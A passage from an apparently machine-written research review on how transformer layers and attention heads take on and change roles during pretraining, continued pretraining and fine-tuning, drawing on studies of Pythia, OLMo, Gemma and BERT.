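| OLMo-1B | 0.39 → 0.80 | 2.05 | 0.07 → 1.08 | 16.5 |
| Amber-7B | 0.30 → 0.52 | 1.71 | 0.03 → 0.37 | 14.1 |

The interaction grew in all 35 combinations of model and window size. In Pythia-1.4B, it stayed near its starting level for the first 2.1 billion tokens, then rose. OLMo's first public checkpoint is at 4 billion tokens, when the growth may already have begun, so OLMo's ratios could be too low. The Pythia measurements stop at 134 billion tokens, less than half of the full run.

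Interaction grew unevenly across depth. In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, it gradually concentrated in a band near the bottom of the stack. Layers 5–8 were the four-layer window with the strongest interaction, and they fall within the range where Lad and colleagues place feature engineering. Removing them raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 35 to about 16,000. Removing layers 18–21, the window with the weakest interaction, raised it to 156.

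The very large ratios for six layers need care because growth compounds across layers. If each layer simply multiplied the stream by a matrix, so that $f_\ell(h)=A_\ell h$, the three-layer term would be exactly $A_3A_2A_1h$, and each further layer would add another factor. After division by the last layer's update, a pair's score would contain roughly one factor and a six-layer score would contain five. If the pair score grows 1.80-fold, as in Pythia-6.9B, the six-layer score would grow about 19-fold ($1.80^5$) without any new kind of joint computation. The measured growth is 64-fold, so compounding explains only part of it in that model. In Amber, the same calculation gives about 15, close to the measured 14. Real layers aren't linear, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the pair ratios are safer to compare between families.

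Kim and Lim also tested whether the interaction affects the model's output. They subtracted $U_T$ from the stream just after the last layer of the window and let the remaining layers run. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place. Removing the interaction raised perplexity more than subtracting the random vector in all 35 cases. For three layers of Pythia-6.9B, it multiplied perplexity by 809, against 2.0 for the random vector. The margin was sometimes small. For four layers of Amber, the factors were 1.1 and 1.04.

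A random vector is a fairly weak control, though. A stream with thousands of dimensions has many directions that have little effect on later layers, and a random vector lies mostly along those. The test therefore shows that the interaction is not noise, but not that it matters more than the rest of a layer's output.

Layers can also interact without building on each other's results. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) describes a pattern in which each layer partly reverses the update of the layer before it. The pattern develops during training and is strongest in the first two-thirds of the stack. A layer that cancels part of the previous layer's output depends on that output as much as one that develops it further, and Kim and Lim's score doesn't distinguish the two.

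### The first recognisable components

Some attention heads take on identifiable jobs at about the time interaction starts to grow. Tigges and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. They used the John-and-Mary sentences and three other simple tasks: choosing a pronoun that fits a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

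In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through training. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in the text, for example, the head predicts "Potter" after the next "Harry". Successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, emerged at around the same time. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name in the John-and-Mary task, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Larger models did not develop these heads sooner, perhaps because all the Pythia models were trained on the same text.

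An induction head usually relies on a head in an earlier layer that records which token came before, so it is a small example of two layers producing a result together. Induction heads appear at about the token count where interaction between layers begins to rise in Pythia-1.4B. The timing suggests a link, but Kim and Lim leave open whether this interaction makes new abilities possible or merely accompanies them.

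### Heads keep changing jobs

Many of these heads later lost their roles. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover at 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, in layer 5, lost that behaviour near the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 gained it. The model's layers are numbered from 0 to 11, so this role moved from the middle of the network to its last layer. A monitor that read successor information just after layer 5 could have lost its signal even though the model's behaviour hardly changed.

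Tigges and colleagues checked whether the algorithm survived such handovers. They first worked out the steps of the John-and-Mary circuit at the end of training. One group of heads detects the repeated name, a second steers the name movers away from it, and the name movers copy the other name. Then, at earlier checkpoints, they measured how much of the effect on the output ran through each of these connections. Once the circuit had formed, the shares stayed roughly constant, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. With the same method, they found no sudden change of algorithm in the larger models, which also tended to keep more of the same components in their circuits. But this is one narrow task that small models can do, and a harder task may allow several algorithms.

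A role can also pass from one head to another within the same layer. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracks heads that help a model distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word. In a 14-million-parameter model, removing one head in layer 3 did harm early in pretraining, while removing the next head in that layer did harm later, so a description of the layer's role would have stayed correct throughout. In a 410-million-parameter model, removing such heads had very small effects, so the larger model may spread the work more widely.

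The turnover appears to be greater for facts. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-7B in *Time Course MechInterp*, using 160 facts from ten relations, such as a country and its capital or a film and its director. They took 40 snapshots between 20 and 838 billion tokens, plus the final model at 2.7 trillion. In each one, they traced every output token back to the heads and feed-forward networks that contributed to it. They sorted these components by how widely they contributed. A general component is active across whole sentences and many facts, a relation-specific one mainly on answers to one type of question, and an answer-specific one only on answers to individual facts.

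The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 of the model's 1,024. General heads increased from 94 to 233, relation-specific heads from 8 to 78, and answer-specific heads from 11 to 99. Most of the active heads were therefore general early on, and most of the specialised heads appeared later. Heads often switched between inactive and specialised roles. The general heads overlapped strongly with those of the final model throughout, but the answer-specific heads had an overlap of only 0.2 even at the last snapshot before the final model, where 1 would mean identical sets.

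That figure is less dramatic than it sounds. The last snapshot before the final model was taken at 838 billion tokens, with more than two-thirds of the training run still to come. The categories also depend on a fixed cut-off. A head counts as answer-specific only if it does not qualify for any broader role, so it can leave the category by becoming slightly more active elsewhere, even if it still does the same thing for the original fact. Hakimi and colleagues report the same trends with other reasonable cut-offs, which supports the general finding that heads change roles but not any exact rate.

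Heads in layers 10–18 of the 32 changed roles less often than those nearer the bottom or the top. The feed-forward networks changed roles even less often. Many of them shifted from general to relation-specific roles at around 150 billion tokens, when the model was getting more than 80% of the facts right, but from the middle layers upwards they hardly changed. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that part of this stability comes from their method, which treated each feed-forward network as one component. Each network contains thousands of neurons, and a unit that large will nearly always contribute to something.

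These results are compatible with the stable algorithm found in the Pythia study, because Tigges and colleagues studied what a group of heads does for one task, while Hakimi and colleagues studied how widely each head is used. A model can recall particular films and directors by the same steps even after it starts using new heads for them.

### Whole layers change less than heads

If heads move around while the stages stay in place, whole layers should be more stable than their parts. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) test this most directly in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*. They skipped one layer at a time in five models from the OLMo-2, SmolLM2 and Pythia families, at five checkpoints each, and counted how often the top-ranked next token changed. They used general text for all five models, and also mathematics and code for three.

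The ranking of layers by importance was similar from one checkpoint to the next, with a median rank correlation of 0.91, but the correlation fell to 0.68 between the first and last checkpoints. The comparison excludes the very first and last layers, so the result doesn't depend on the special importance of those two. However, the first checkpoint comes about a tenth of the way through training, when many components have already formed. The experiment therefore tests whether the ranking persists but provides little evidence about how it arose.

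Although the ranking stayed fairly stable, the importance of some layers changed a good deal. About a fifth of the layers accounted for a median of 65% of all the change between the first and last checkpoints. In SmolLM2, five of the 22 layers tested accounted for 85% of it on general text. The changes on two kinds of text predicted the changes on the third with a correlation of about 0.94, so they were features of each run rather than of the test sentences. The least important layers were the least predictable. In Pythia-1.4B, only a fifth of the layers that mattered least at the first checkpoint were still in that group at the end, so a layer that seems idle may not remain idle.

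Skipping a layer can do more harm later in training because the layer writes a larger update, or because the layers after it react more strongly to a gap of the same size. Tao and colleagues separated these two effects in six training runs of Pythia-160M and found that layers became more important mainly because they wrote larger updates. Between steps 14,000 and 143,000, the average update grew from 39% to 59% of the size of the residual stream. The reaction to gaps of equal size fell slightly on average, although it rose for the smallest gaps.

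The same growth could account for some of the interaction that Kim and Lim measured. Their score corrects for the size of the last layer's update but not for the sizes of earlier layers' updates. If the earlier layers make larger updates, they will tend to influence the later ones more, even if the later layers process their input as before. This growth is not universal, since OLMo-2 7B's average update stayed at 39% of the stream and skipping a layer did slightly less harm at the end than at the start.

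### Do the early layers settle first?

In some settings, a transformer's early layers settle before its later ones, as one might expect given that later layers work on what earlier layers produce. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) follows a transformer that learns an artificial language whose statistics can be calculated exactly. At first the model uses only patterns of two or three neighbouring tokens, and only its initial layers are active. Later, the middle layers encode the deepest structure of the sentence, and the second half of the network refines the prediction.

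*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) finds something similar in Pythia, using measures of how widely each layer spreads out its representations. The earliest layers change little after the initial phase of training, and the middle layers change most. That would make sense if the early layers mainly assemble words from fragments, because the model can learn which fragments belong together without learning much else.

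An intervention points the same way. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Residual Warmup for Language Model Pretraining*, multiply each layer's update by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 during training, and make it rise more slowly in deeper layers:

$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+\alpha_\ell(t)\,f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

The deeper layers therefore have little effect until the early ones have had time to settle. Models trained this way learned faster and performed better afterwards, which is good evidence that the bottom-up order helps. It is weaker evidence that ordinary training follows that order, because a model that already did so would gain less from the change.

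There is also indirect evidence for the opposite order. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracks how many dimensions each layer's representations occupy while small models learn eight artificial tasks. Before a model can do a task, its representations collapse into fewer dimensions, and the collapse is greatest in the layers nearest the output. This happened in all 32 combinations of task and model size for which layers were compared, and at the low point the last layer's representations occupied 30–84% fewer dimensions than the first layer's. Once the model had learned the task, the middle layers expanded again while the last layer stayed compressed. The evidence is indirect because it mainly shows the order in which layers compress, and a layer that has compressed its output hasn't necessarily settled into its final role.

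Larger language models don't follow a single order either. In the BLOOM probing study, the first layer's ability to identify languages changed more than any other layer's, and much of that change came after step 100,000. By contrast, Riemenschneider and Frank found that neurons for particular concepts, such as "house", had largely reached their final distribution across the layers by that step. Tao and colleagues found that the importance of layers changed most in the shallowest third of OLMo-2 1B, OLMo-2 7B and SmolLM2, but in deeper layers of OLMo-2 13B and Pythia-1.4B. The Pythia result agrees with what Skean and colleagues found for Pythia. In several of the other models, early layers probably don't settle first.

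### How unevenly the layers use their width

Another way to follow the layers' differentiation is to measure how much of its capacity each one uses. A feed-forward network expands the residual stream into a wider vector before compressing it again. Kim (2026), in *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (not the Kim of the functional-depth study), counts how many dimensions of that wide vector a layer really needs. The method finds the principal components of about 100,000 activations and takes the smallest number that can rebuild an activation with an average cosine similarity of 0.99. If layer $\ell$ needs $d_\ell$ components out of a width of $D_\ell$, the spread across layers is the standard deviation

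$$\sigma_{99}=\operatorname{std}_\ell\left(\frac{d_\ell}{D_\ell}\right).$$

A value of zero means that all layers use the same share of their width. In 76% of 58 finished models, the middle third of the layers used a larger share than the rest. In a randomly initialised Qwen2.5-3B, the middle layers did not use a larger share, and layers used about 91% of their width on average, so the pattern comes from training, not the architecture.

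The spread rose from the first checkpoint to a peak in 20 of 21 pretraining runs, consistent with other evidence that layers start alike and become more different. In ten of the runs, it later fell by more than 10%. It fell by 53% in OLMo-2-7B, from about 0.13 to 0.06, and by 60% in OLMo-2-1B. None of the eight Pythia runs showed such a fall, and neither did Amber. Length of training doesn't explain the difference, because some small Pythia models were trained for very long relative to their size. Much work on circuits relies on Pythia, so it may understate how much layers change late in pretraining.

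After pretraining the spread changed much less. Here annealing means a short final phase of pretraining on selected data.

| Model | Further training | Change in spread |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | post-training | −1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | post-training | −4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | continued pretraining on code | −0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | post-training of the code model | −9.4% |
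| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | continued pretraining on mathematics | +4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | post-training of the mathematics model | −1.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | annealing on 50 billion tokens | −0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | distillation | −26% |

Kim infers that pretraining largely fixes how unevenly the layers use their width. The figures are consistent with this, but they don't follow any single model through both pretraining and post-training. The large fall comes from OLMo-2, and all the post-training figures come from Qwen. Post-training is also usually far shorter than pretraining, and might change the spread more if it lasted as long. The exception for distillation is based on one checkpoint.

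The spread is also a single number for the whole model, so it would not change if two layers swapped profiles. A steady spread therefore can't establish that a particular layer has kept its role, let alone its mechanism or directions.

### Stable patterns with changing parts

A model's degree of specialisation can stay nearly constant while the neurons responsible for it change. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports this in OLMoE, a model that sends each token through a few of its many small feed-forward networks. After 20 billion tokens, the sets of neurons most important for the same subject domain overlapped by 71%, compared with 21% for different domains. That gap of about 50 points varied by less than four points over the rest of pretraining and post-training. Yet the ranking of neurons by importance correlated at only 0.34 between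 the first and last pretraining checkpoints.

How settled a role appears therefore depends on the size of the unit. The broad order of layers is recognisable from early in pretraining to the end, although the importance of individual layers can still change considerably. Which attention heads and neurons perform a given function keeps changing long after the model has learned the task. If the middle layers build features at one checkpoint, it is reasonable to expect that they still do at a late one, but a claim about a particular head needs a new test at each checkpoint. None of these experiments tested a frozen probe on later checkpoints of the same pretraining run, so they don't show whether directions keep their roles.

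## Does continued pretraining on new data move the roles?

Touchent and de la Clergerie's experiments with biomedical encoders are the strongest evidence that continued pretraining can change the early layers and that the change can last. This goes against a common rule of thumb that the early layers are general-purpose, so developers can leave them alone and let the later layers adapt. Part of the support for that rule comes from earlier work, which Touchent and de la Clergerie cite, where fine-tuning BERT on tasks changed mainly its top layers.

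### A detour that changed the early layers

The French encoder from their seed comparison has 22 layers and about 150 million parameters. It trained on next-word prediction for 10 billion tokens, then returned to predicting masked words for another billion. The baseline predicted masked words throughout, with the same data and computing budget. In that comparison, the period of next-word prediction changed layers 0–7 far more than a new seed did.

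Returning to the old objective did not undo this. In a longer return, the average difference across layers varied by only 0.6 points between 1.5 billion tokens and about 9.5 billion, roughly the length of the training on the other objective.

Touchent and de la Clergerie tested whether the early layers mattered for the result by freezing blocks of layers so their weights could not change during training. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over eight French biomedical tasks and nine fine-tuning seeds.

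| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| Masked words throughout | 58.9 |
| Detour, all layers trained | 61.6 |
| Detour, layers 0–7 frozen during next-word training | 59.3 |
| Detour, layers 8–14 frozen during next-word training | 61.2 |
| Detour, layers 0–7 frozen during the return | 61.2 |

The detour gained 2.8 points before rounding. Freezing layers 0–7 removed most of that gain, and the rest was too small to distinguish from chance. Freezing layers 8–14 reduced the gain by only 0.4 points. The gain therefore depended on letting the early layers change during next-word training. Changes to the last third of the network may also have been necessary, since nobody tested freezing layers 15–21. The freezing tests cover only one model.

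### A new job, or the old job on new words?

CKA ignores rotation, so the early layers did more than rotate their output. They changed which texts they represent as similar, but this doesn't establish that they took on a new role. The comparison used one averaged activation per text, whereas the best-known role of early layers, assembling words from fragments, happens at single tokens. It is quite possible that layers 0–7 kept assembling words and learned many French medical ones. Testing this would require activation patching like Busigin and Pinter's, before and after the continued pretraining.

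A second experiment suggests that the rest of the network had adapted to the altered early layers. Touchent and de la Clergerie copied blocks of layers from the detour model into the baseline model, then trained a simple classifier on the output of the combined model. The task was classifying clinical cases, where the two models differed most.

| Layers copied into the baseline | F1 | Share of the gap recovered |
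|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 0% |
| 0–7 | 31.9 | −12% |
| 8–14 | 35.3 | 35% |
| 15–21 | 32.4 | −6% |
| The complete detour model | 39.9 | 100% |

The early layers had to change during training, but copying them alone into the baseline gave no benefit. The most likely reason is that the trained model's later layers had adapted to the output of the new early layers, and the baseline's later layers had not. Copying only the attention parts of all the layers recovered 15% of the gap between the two models, and copying only the MLPs recovered 35%, so neither type of component alone accounted for the benefit.

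The early layers may have changed so much because next-word prediction gives the model a training signal at every token, while masked-word training gives one at only 15–30% of them. The new domain probably mattered as well. The French model, which hadn't been trained on dedicated biomedical sources before, gained 2.8 points, while an English model that had probably been trained on such text gained 0.5 from a detour of the same length. However, next-word training also stops each token from drawing on the words after it, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this change from that of the denser signal.

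The finding may not carry over to decoders, the models most people use, which are trained to predict the next word from the start. As a control, Touchent and de la Clergerie ran the detour in reverse on Gemma-3, Google's 270-million-parameter decoder, training it on masked words and then returning it to next-word prediction. The lasting difference was 26.3%, compared with 67.2% for a French encoder with 350 million parameters. Next-word prediction trains on every word, so returning to it may erase more of the detour. But the two models also differ in family, language and original training data, and the researchers treat the comparison as exploratory.

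### Training the shallow half of a small model

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, recommend training the early layers and freezing the late ones, the reverse of the rule of thumb. They first tested the model on 500 short prompts about opposites, such as "hot" and "cold". The logit lens showed that the probability of the model's eventual answer changed most in the deep layers. When they zeroed the activations of the example words after one layer at a time, the effect on the output varied most from layer to layer in the shallow layers. They concluded that deep layers carry out the task and that shallow ones are better suited to absorbing new material. This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, because zeroing an activation is very different from gradually changing the weights.

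They then trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, on 262 billion tokens of Chinese text in three ways and tested it on two Chinese exams, C-Eval and CMMLU. The last row comes from the *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), which tested the same base model for comparison with its own model.

| Version of Qwen3-0.6B-Base | C-Eval | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow half trained, deep half frozen | 29.4% | 28.3% |
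| All layers trained | 26.6% | 25.1% |
| Deep half trained, shallow half frozen | 25.4% | 25.2% |
| No further training | 54.7% | 53.3% |

Both exams offer four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. All three trained models score close to that, and the untouched model scores about twice as high. The untouched model's prompt included five worked examples and the others' prompts had none, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points. The instruction-trained version of the same model reached 44.1% on C-Eval without examples, although it did write out its reasoning.

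So the experiment mainly measures damage. Training the shallow half seems to have done slightly less damage than the alternatives, which is some evidence that the deep half held abilities worth protecting, but poor evidence that shallow layers are the right place to learn. Even among the continuations that Wu and colleagues picked as good examples, one has Shanghai becoming the capital of China after 1949. They report a standard deviation of zero over five runs, but those runs re-evaluated the same trained models rather than repeating the training.

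Scores this close to guessing can also change for reasons unrelated to knowledge. *Adapting Qwen3 to Tajik from 0.6B to 8B* (2026) reports that the same base model, after further training on Tajik, predicted Tajik text almost as well as one of the 8-billion-parameter versions. But its reading comprehension stayed near chance at 30.9%, and it chose the same answer letter on 55% of the questions. The 8-billion-parameter model's comprehension improved by 7.4 to 9.9 points, so results from the smallest models may not apply to larger ones.

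### New languages change different depths for different tasks

Better evidence on decoders comes from Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*. They trained Gemma-3-4B on 25 billion tokens in 32 languages from five families. Reading comprehension fell from 69.9% to 60.2%, while translation improved from 33.3 to 53.7 on ChrF, a score out of 100 for how closely the characters match a reference translation. To find the layers responsible, they put a block of layers back to its original weights $\theta^0$ and left the rest as trained. More generally, for a block $G$ they set

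$$\theta_G(\alpha)=\theta_G^0+\alpha\,(\theta_G^{\text{trained}}-\theta_G^0),$$

where $\alpha=0$ restores the old weights and $\alpha=1$ keeps the new ones. These are the effects of fully restoring six of the model's 34 layers at a time:

| Layers restored | Comprehension (points) | Translation (ChrF) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | +2.2 | +0.3 |
| 5–10 | +4.1 | +0.8 |
| 10–15 | +5.9 | −3.5 |
| 24–29 | −0.3 | −4.3 |
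| 27–32 | +0.4 | −18.5 |
| 28–33 | +0.7 | −8.0 |

The damage to comprehension was mostly in the middle layers, and the improvement in translation was mostly near the end. This roughly fits the three-stage account, in which the middle layers do language-independent work and the last layers convert the result into words. However, part of the −18.5 from restoring layers 27–32 may come from a new final layer receiving input from old ones. Restoring layers 28–33, which included the final layer, did less than half as much harm.

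The translation scores may also reflect more than language learning. Gemma already predicted Russian text well, and its perplexity on that text fell only from 10.4 to 9.4, yet its Russian translation score rose from 22.2 to 56.7. Much of that improvement probably came from giving translations in the expected form. Changes to late layers can also disrupt the form of the output. A version trained only on Austronesian languages returned nothing for 39–58% of translation prompts, depending on the run. Restoring layers 27–32 cut this to 7% but made the model worse at predicting Austronesian text.

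For the early layers, the effect depended on the language. Restoring the first nine layers raised scores for translation into English by 4.4 points for Romance languages and 3.5 for Slavic, so training had made those layers worse for these languages. It lowered scores by 3.3 points for Indic languages and 1.7 for Austronesian, where training had helped. Text prediction also improved least for Romance and Slavic languages, which suggests that the early layers already handled them well. Germanic languages were a partial exception, since their text prediction improved a lot but restoring the early layers still helped slightly.

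The experiment also gives indirect evidence about the directions along which layers write, although Ahuja and Blevins did not measure them. The original layers 10–15 worked better in the retrained network than the retrained ones did, at least for comprehension, which would be unlikely if the surrounding layers had started writing along completely different directions. Touchent and de la Clergerie found the opposite when they moved early layers between encoders. One difference is that Gemma's original layers went back into a direct descendant of the same model, whereas the encoders had been trained on different objectives. A frozen probe would test the directions more precisely.

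The freezing results were similar for comprehension. Models trained on one language family with layers 10–15 frozen averaged 71.1%, compared with 69.6% when every layer was trained and 69.9% for the original model. They also learned to predict the new text almost as well as the fully trained models, with perplexity falling from 10.19 to 7.56, compared with 7.30 for full training. Freezing layers 5–10 helped translation in only two of the five families. On related languages left out of the training, no version with protected layers beat the original model at comprehension. These results all come from one model of moderate size.

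Some developers choose layers on this principle. *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models* (Owodunni and Kumar, 2025) adds Galician, Swahili or Urdu to Llama 3.1 8B by applying LoRA to only the first ten and last two layers. It also trains the input and output vocabulary. *Enemray* (2026) uses the same selection for Hassaniya, an Arabic dialect, and leaves the middle 30 of 42 layers fixed until supervised fine-tuning. *ELO* (2026) trains only the first and last layers.

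The benefit of choosing layers this way looks modest. Training all of Llama's weights on Urdu cut its average score on an inference benchmark from 47.6% to 37.6%. LoRA on every layer kept it at 44.8%, and LoRA on the selected layers kept it at 45.6%, so most of the improvement over full training came from LoRA itself. The selected-layer version also learned slightly less Urdu. Owodunni and Kumar varied only how many early and final layers they trained, so they have no comparison run with just the middle layers trained.

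### New facts in the existing structure

Learning facts may change the parts of the network without rearranging its stages. Kim's measurements suggest this, since continued pretraining on code or mathematics hardly changed how unevenly the layers use their width. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained four small models on biographies of invented people, which included their birthdays, cities and employers. At successive checkpoints, they extracted the circuit for recalling these facts.

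The circuits changed quickly at first. Mover heads, which carry the answer to the position where the model outputs it, appeared in the middle and deeper layers, while heads that respond to the type of fact became rarer there. The connections within the circuits then largely stopped changing, but recall kept improving. In GPT-2 small, circuits with the later connections eventually performed 54% better than circuits with the earlier ones, even when both used weights from the same checkpoint.

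Ou and colleagues describe a deep-to-shallow pattern in which the deeper layers first learn to extract an answer, and the lower layers then enrich what they store about each person. The evidence from attention heads directly supports the first part. The second is more of an inference, based on recall improving after the wiring had settled, and better computation in the deeper layers could also explain that improvement. Either way, the results for new facts fit the division of labour that earlier research found for old ones, with lower layers describing the subject and deeper attention heads picking out the answer. These results come from models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, trained on invented biographies that are much tidier than real text.

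### When the early layers can be left alone

The rule of thumb is most plausible when the original training already covered the new text, including its script and technical vocabulary, and when the objective stays the same. The French encoder met neither condition. Gemma's objective stayed the same, and the rule would have worked for the Romance and Slavic languages but not the Indic and Austronesian ones.

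Which layers to freeze also depends on what the developer wants to protect. Freezing only Gemma's first six layers might have saved some comprehension, but the larger recoverable loss was in later layers. The mix of data can matter as much as the choice of layers. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) found that leaving English out of the training text hardly affected how well a model predicted the new language, but soon damaged its ability to learn from examples in a prompt. The paper links this damage to a large shift in the weights.

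Training a model that already handles Spanish on Spanish legal text, mixed with some of the kind of data it was trained on before, probably meets these conditions. Adding Urdu to Llama 3.1 probably doesn't, because the tokenizer splits Urdu script into many small fragments that the early layers would have to learn to combine.

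## Does supervised fine-tuning change what the last layers do?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually changes the last layers most, but little evidence suggests that it changes their role. In the most direct comparison of base models with their fine-tuned versions, the last layer remained very similar and still compressed the representation shortly before the output. Part of the extra change near the output seems to come from how training distributes updates across the layers, regardless of what the layers do.

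### The early findings on BERT

The belief that fine-tuning mainly affects the top of the network comes from work on BERT. Developers adapted BERT to one task at a time by adding a small output layer and training the whole model briefly on labelled examples. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) compared every head's attention patterns before and after fine-tuning on each of seven tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether one sentence implies another. In six of the seven tasks, the last two of the 12 layers changed most, and they concluded that these layers encode task-specific features.

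The new attention patterns only weakly support that conclusion. Few heads paid more attention to nouns, objects or negations after fine-tuning, and most of the attention still went to BERT's special markers. According to *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of this research, the changes in the last two layers directed attention to the marker that separates sentences. Heads may attend to that marker when they have nothing to contribute, so fine-tuning may partly have trained BERT to ignore some information.

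In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) used a similarity score much like CKA and found that how deep the changes went depended on the task. Training on reading comprehension or on inference between sentences changed mainly the top layers, while training on grammatical structure changed the model from about layer 5 upwards. The changes were also smaller on text unlike the training data.

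Merchant and colleagues then trained new probes for grammatical and semantic properties on the fine-tuned models. Most scores fell by 0.5 to 2 points, about as much as they varied between fine-tuning seeds, so the old information was still available, whether or not the model used it. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) similarly reports that even the higher layers kept a correlation above 0.5 with their original representations.

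The top layers change during fine-tuning, and a freezing experiment suggests that training only them is enough for most tasks. In *What Would Elsa Do?*, Lee, Tang and Lin (2019) fine-tuned only the last quarter of BERT's layers and kept at least 90% of the full model's quality on most tasks. Accuracy on inference between sentences, for example, was 82.0%, compared with 84.2% for the full model. The main exception was judging whether a sentence is grammatical, where the score fell from 58.3 to 47.5. When they trained only the output layer, the average fell to 64% of full quality.

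All of this concerns a small encoder that learns to output a label. When developers turn a base model into an assistant, the model keeps its vocabulary and next-token objective, and the new examples mainly teach it what a good answer looks like. The role of the last layers might therefore be less likely to change.

### Base models and their fine-tuned versions

Zhao and colleagues compared the base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations over each text and calculated CKA between the two versions at each layer. In OLMo2-32B, which has 64 layers, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer.

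That is a clear drop, but 0.94 is still high. The two French encoders that Touchent and de la Clergerie trained with different seeds had an average CKA of only about 0.50. The models and training differ too much for a direct comparison, but the lower score shows how much representations can differ between two networks that do the same task.

The change near the output looks much larger when measured by the distance between the two models' mean activations. This distance stayed below 1 for most of OLMo2-32B's layers, then rose to more than 12 in the last five. It is in absolute units, and activations grow a great deal near the output, so part of the rise reflects their size. The shift could still affect a monitor that uses a fixed threshold.

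It is unclear how much of the difference comes from SFT itself. Zhao and colleagues report a check with different random seeds, but each released model comes from a single training run, so the check doesn't show how much the results would vary if the fine-tuning were repeated. They also list OLMo-2-Instruct as a product of SFT alone, but its developer, Ai2, followed SFT with preference training and reinforcement learning. Ai2 released the SFT checkpoints separately. If the comparison used the Instruct models, some of the change came from the later training steps.

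High similarity can also hide changes in detail. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found that activations before and after SFT had a very high cosine similarity, yet a sparse autoencoder described them noticeably differently. A sparse autoencoder is a learned dictionary that rewrites an activation as a few active features, many of which people can interpret. SFT may change specific features that contribute little to the overall activation. Alternatively, the dictionary, which Chopra took from the base model, may be oversensitive to small shifts in its input.

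### The same curves in both models

Zhao and colleagues also measured each model separately and compared the resulting curves. One measure was effective rank, which estimates how many directions a layer's activations really spread over. If $\sigma_j$ are the singular values of the matrix of activations, then

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\log p_j\Big),\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}.$$

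Activations that spread evenly over ten directions have an effective rank of 10, and those that lie almost entirely along one direction have an effective rank close to 1.

In both the base and fine-tuned models, effective rank changed sharply at the first layer, stayed on a plateau through the middle of the network and collapsed over roughly the last fifth. In OLMo2-13B, the scaled value fell from about 0.05 on the plateau to below 0.01. The final compression was therefore present before SFT, and SFT left it in the same place. This is good evidence that the broad stages keep their locations. It is much weaker evidence that their mechanisms or directions stay the same, because the representations at two layers can spread over equally many directions while encoding entirely different properties.

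Zhao and colleagues also read the next token directly from each layer. In OLMo2-32B, accuracy stayed below 5% for the first 50 layers, then rose above 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, before falling to 52% at the last layer. They link this late rise to the emergence of task adaptation. But the logit lens shows predictions forming late in base models too, so the rise mostly reflects what late layers do even without SFT and can't show what SFT added.

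A more modest explanation fits these results. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier findings that SFT mainly changes the probabilities of stylistic tokens and leaves the underlying content largely unchanged. A base model might follow a question with another question, while its fine-tuned version starts to answer. In both cases, the last layers can still convert the model's internal content into next-token scores, even though a different token scores highest.

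### Swapping and training blocks of layers

If SFT had given the last layers a new role, replacing the fine-tuned model's last layers with the base model's, or the reverse, should noticeably hurt performance. Zhao and colleagues tried such swaps. In OLMo2-13B, swapping the first fifth of the layers lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.001, swapping the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003.

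They see an inverted U in these numbers, with the middle layers as the best place for new knowledge, but a difference of 0.003 is three questions in a thousand and could easily be chance. The more useful result is that the blocks were almost interchangeable. As with Gemma's restored layers, this suggests that the directions that matter for these questions had changed little. MMLU is a poor test of instruction-following, though, because a base model can already answer multiple-choice questions. Swapping blocks might do much more damage to the form of a long answer.

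Their training experiment produced larger differences. They divided each model into five equal blocks and added LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, to some blocks but not others. The number of trainable parameters stayed nearly the same. These are the scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Model | LoRA in every block | Best selection | Blocks in the best selection, counted from the input |
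|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 28% | 37.5% | second |
| OLMo2-13B | 27% | 30% | second to fourth |
| OLMo2-32B | 29% | 32% | second and third |

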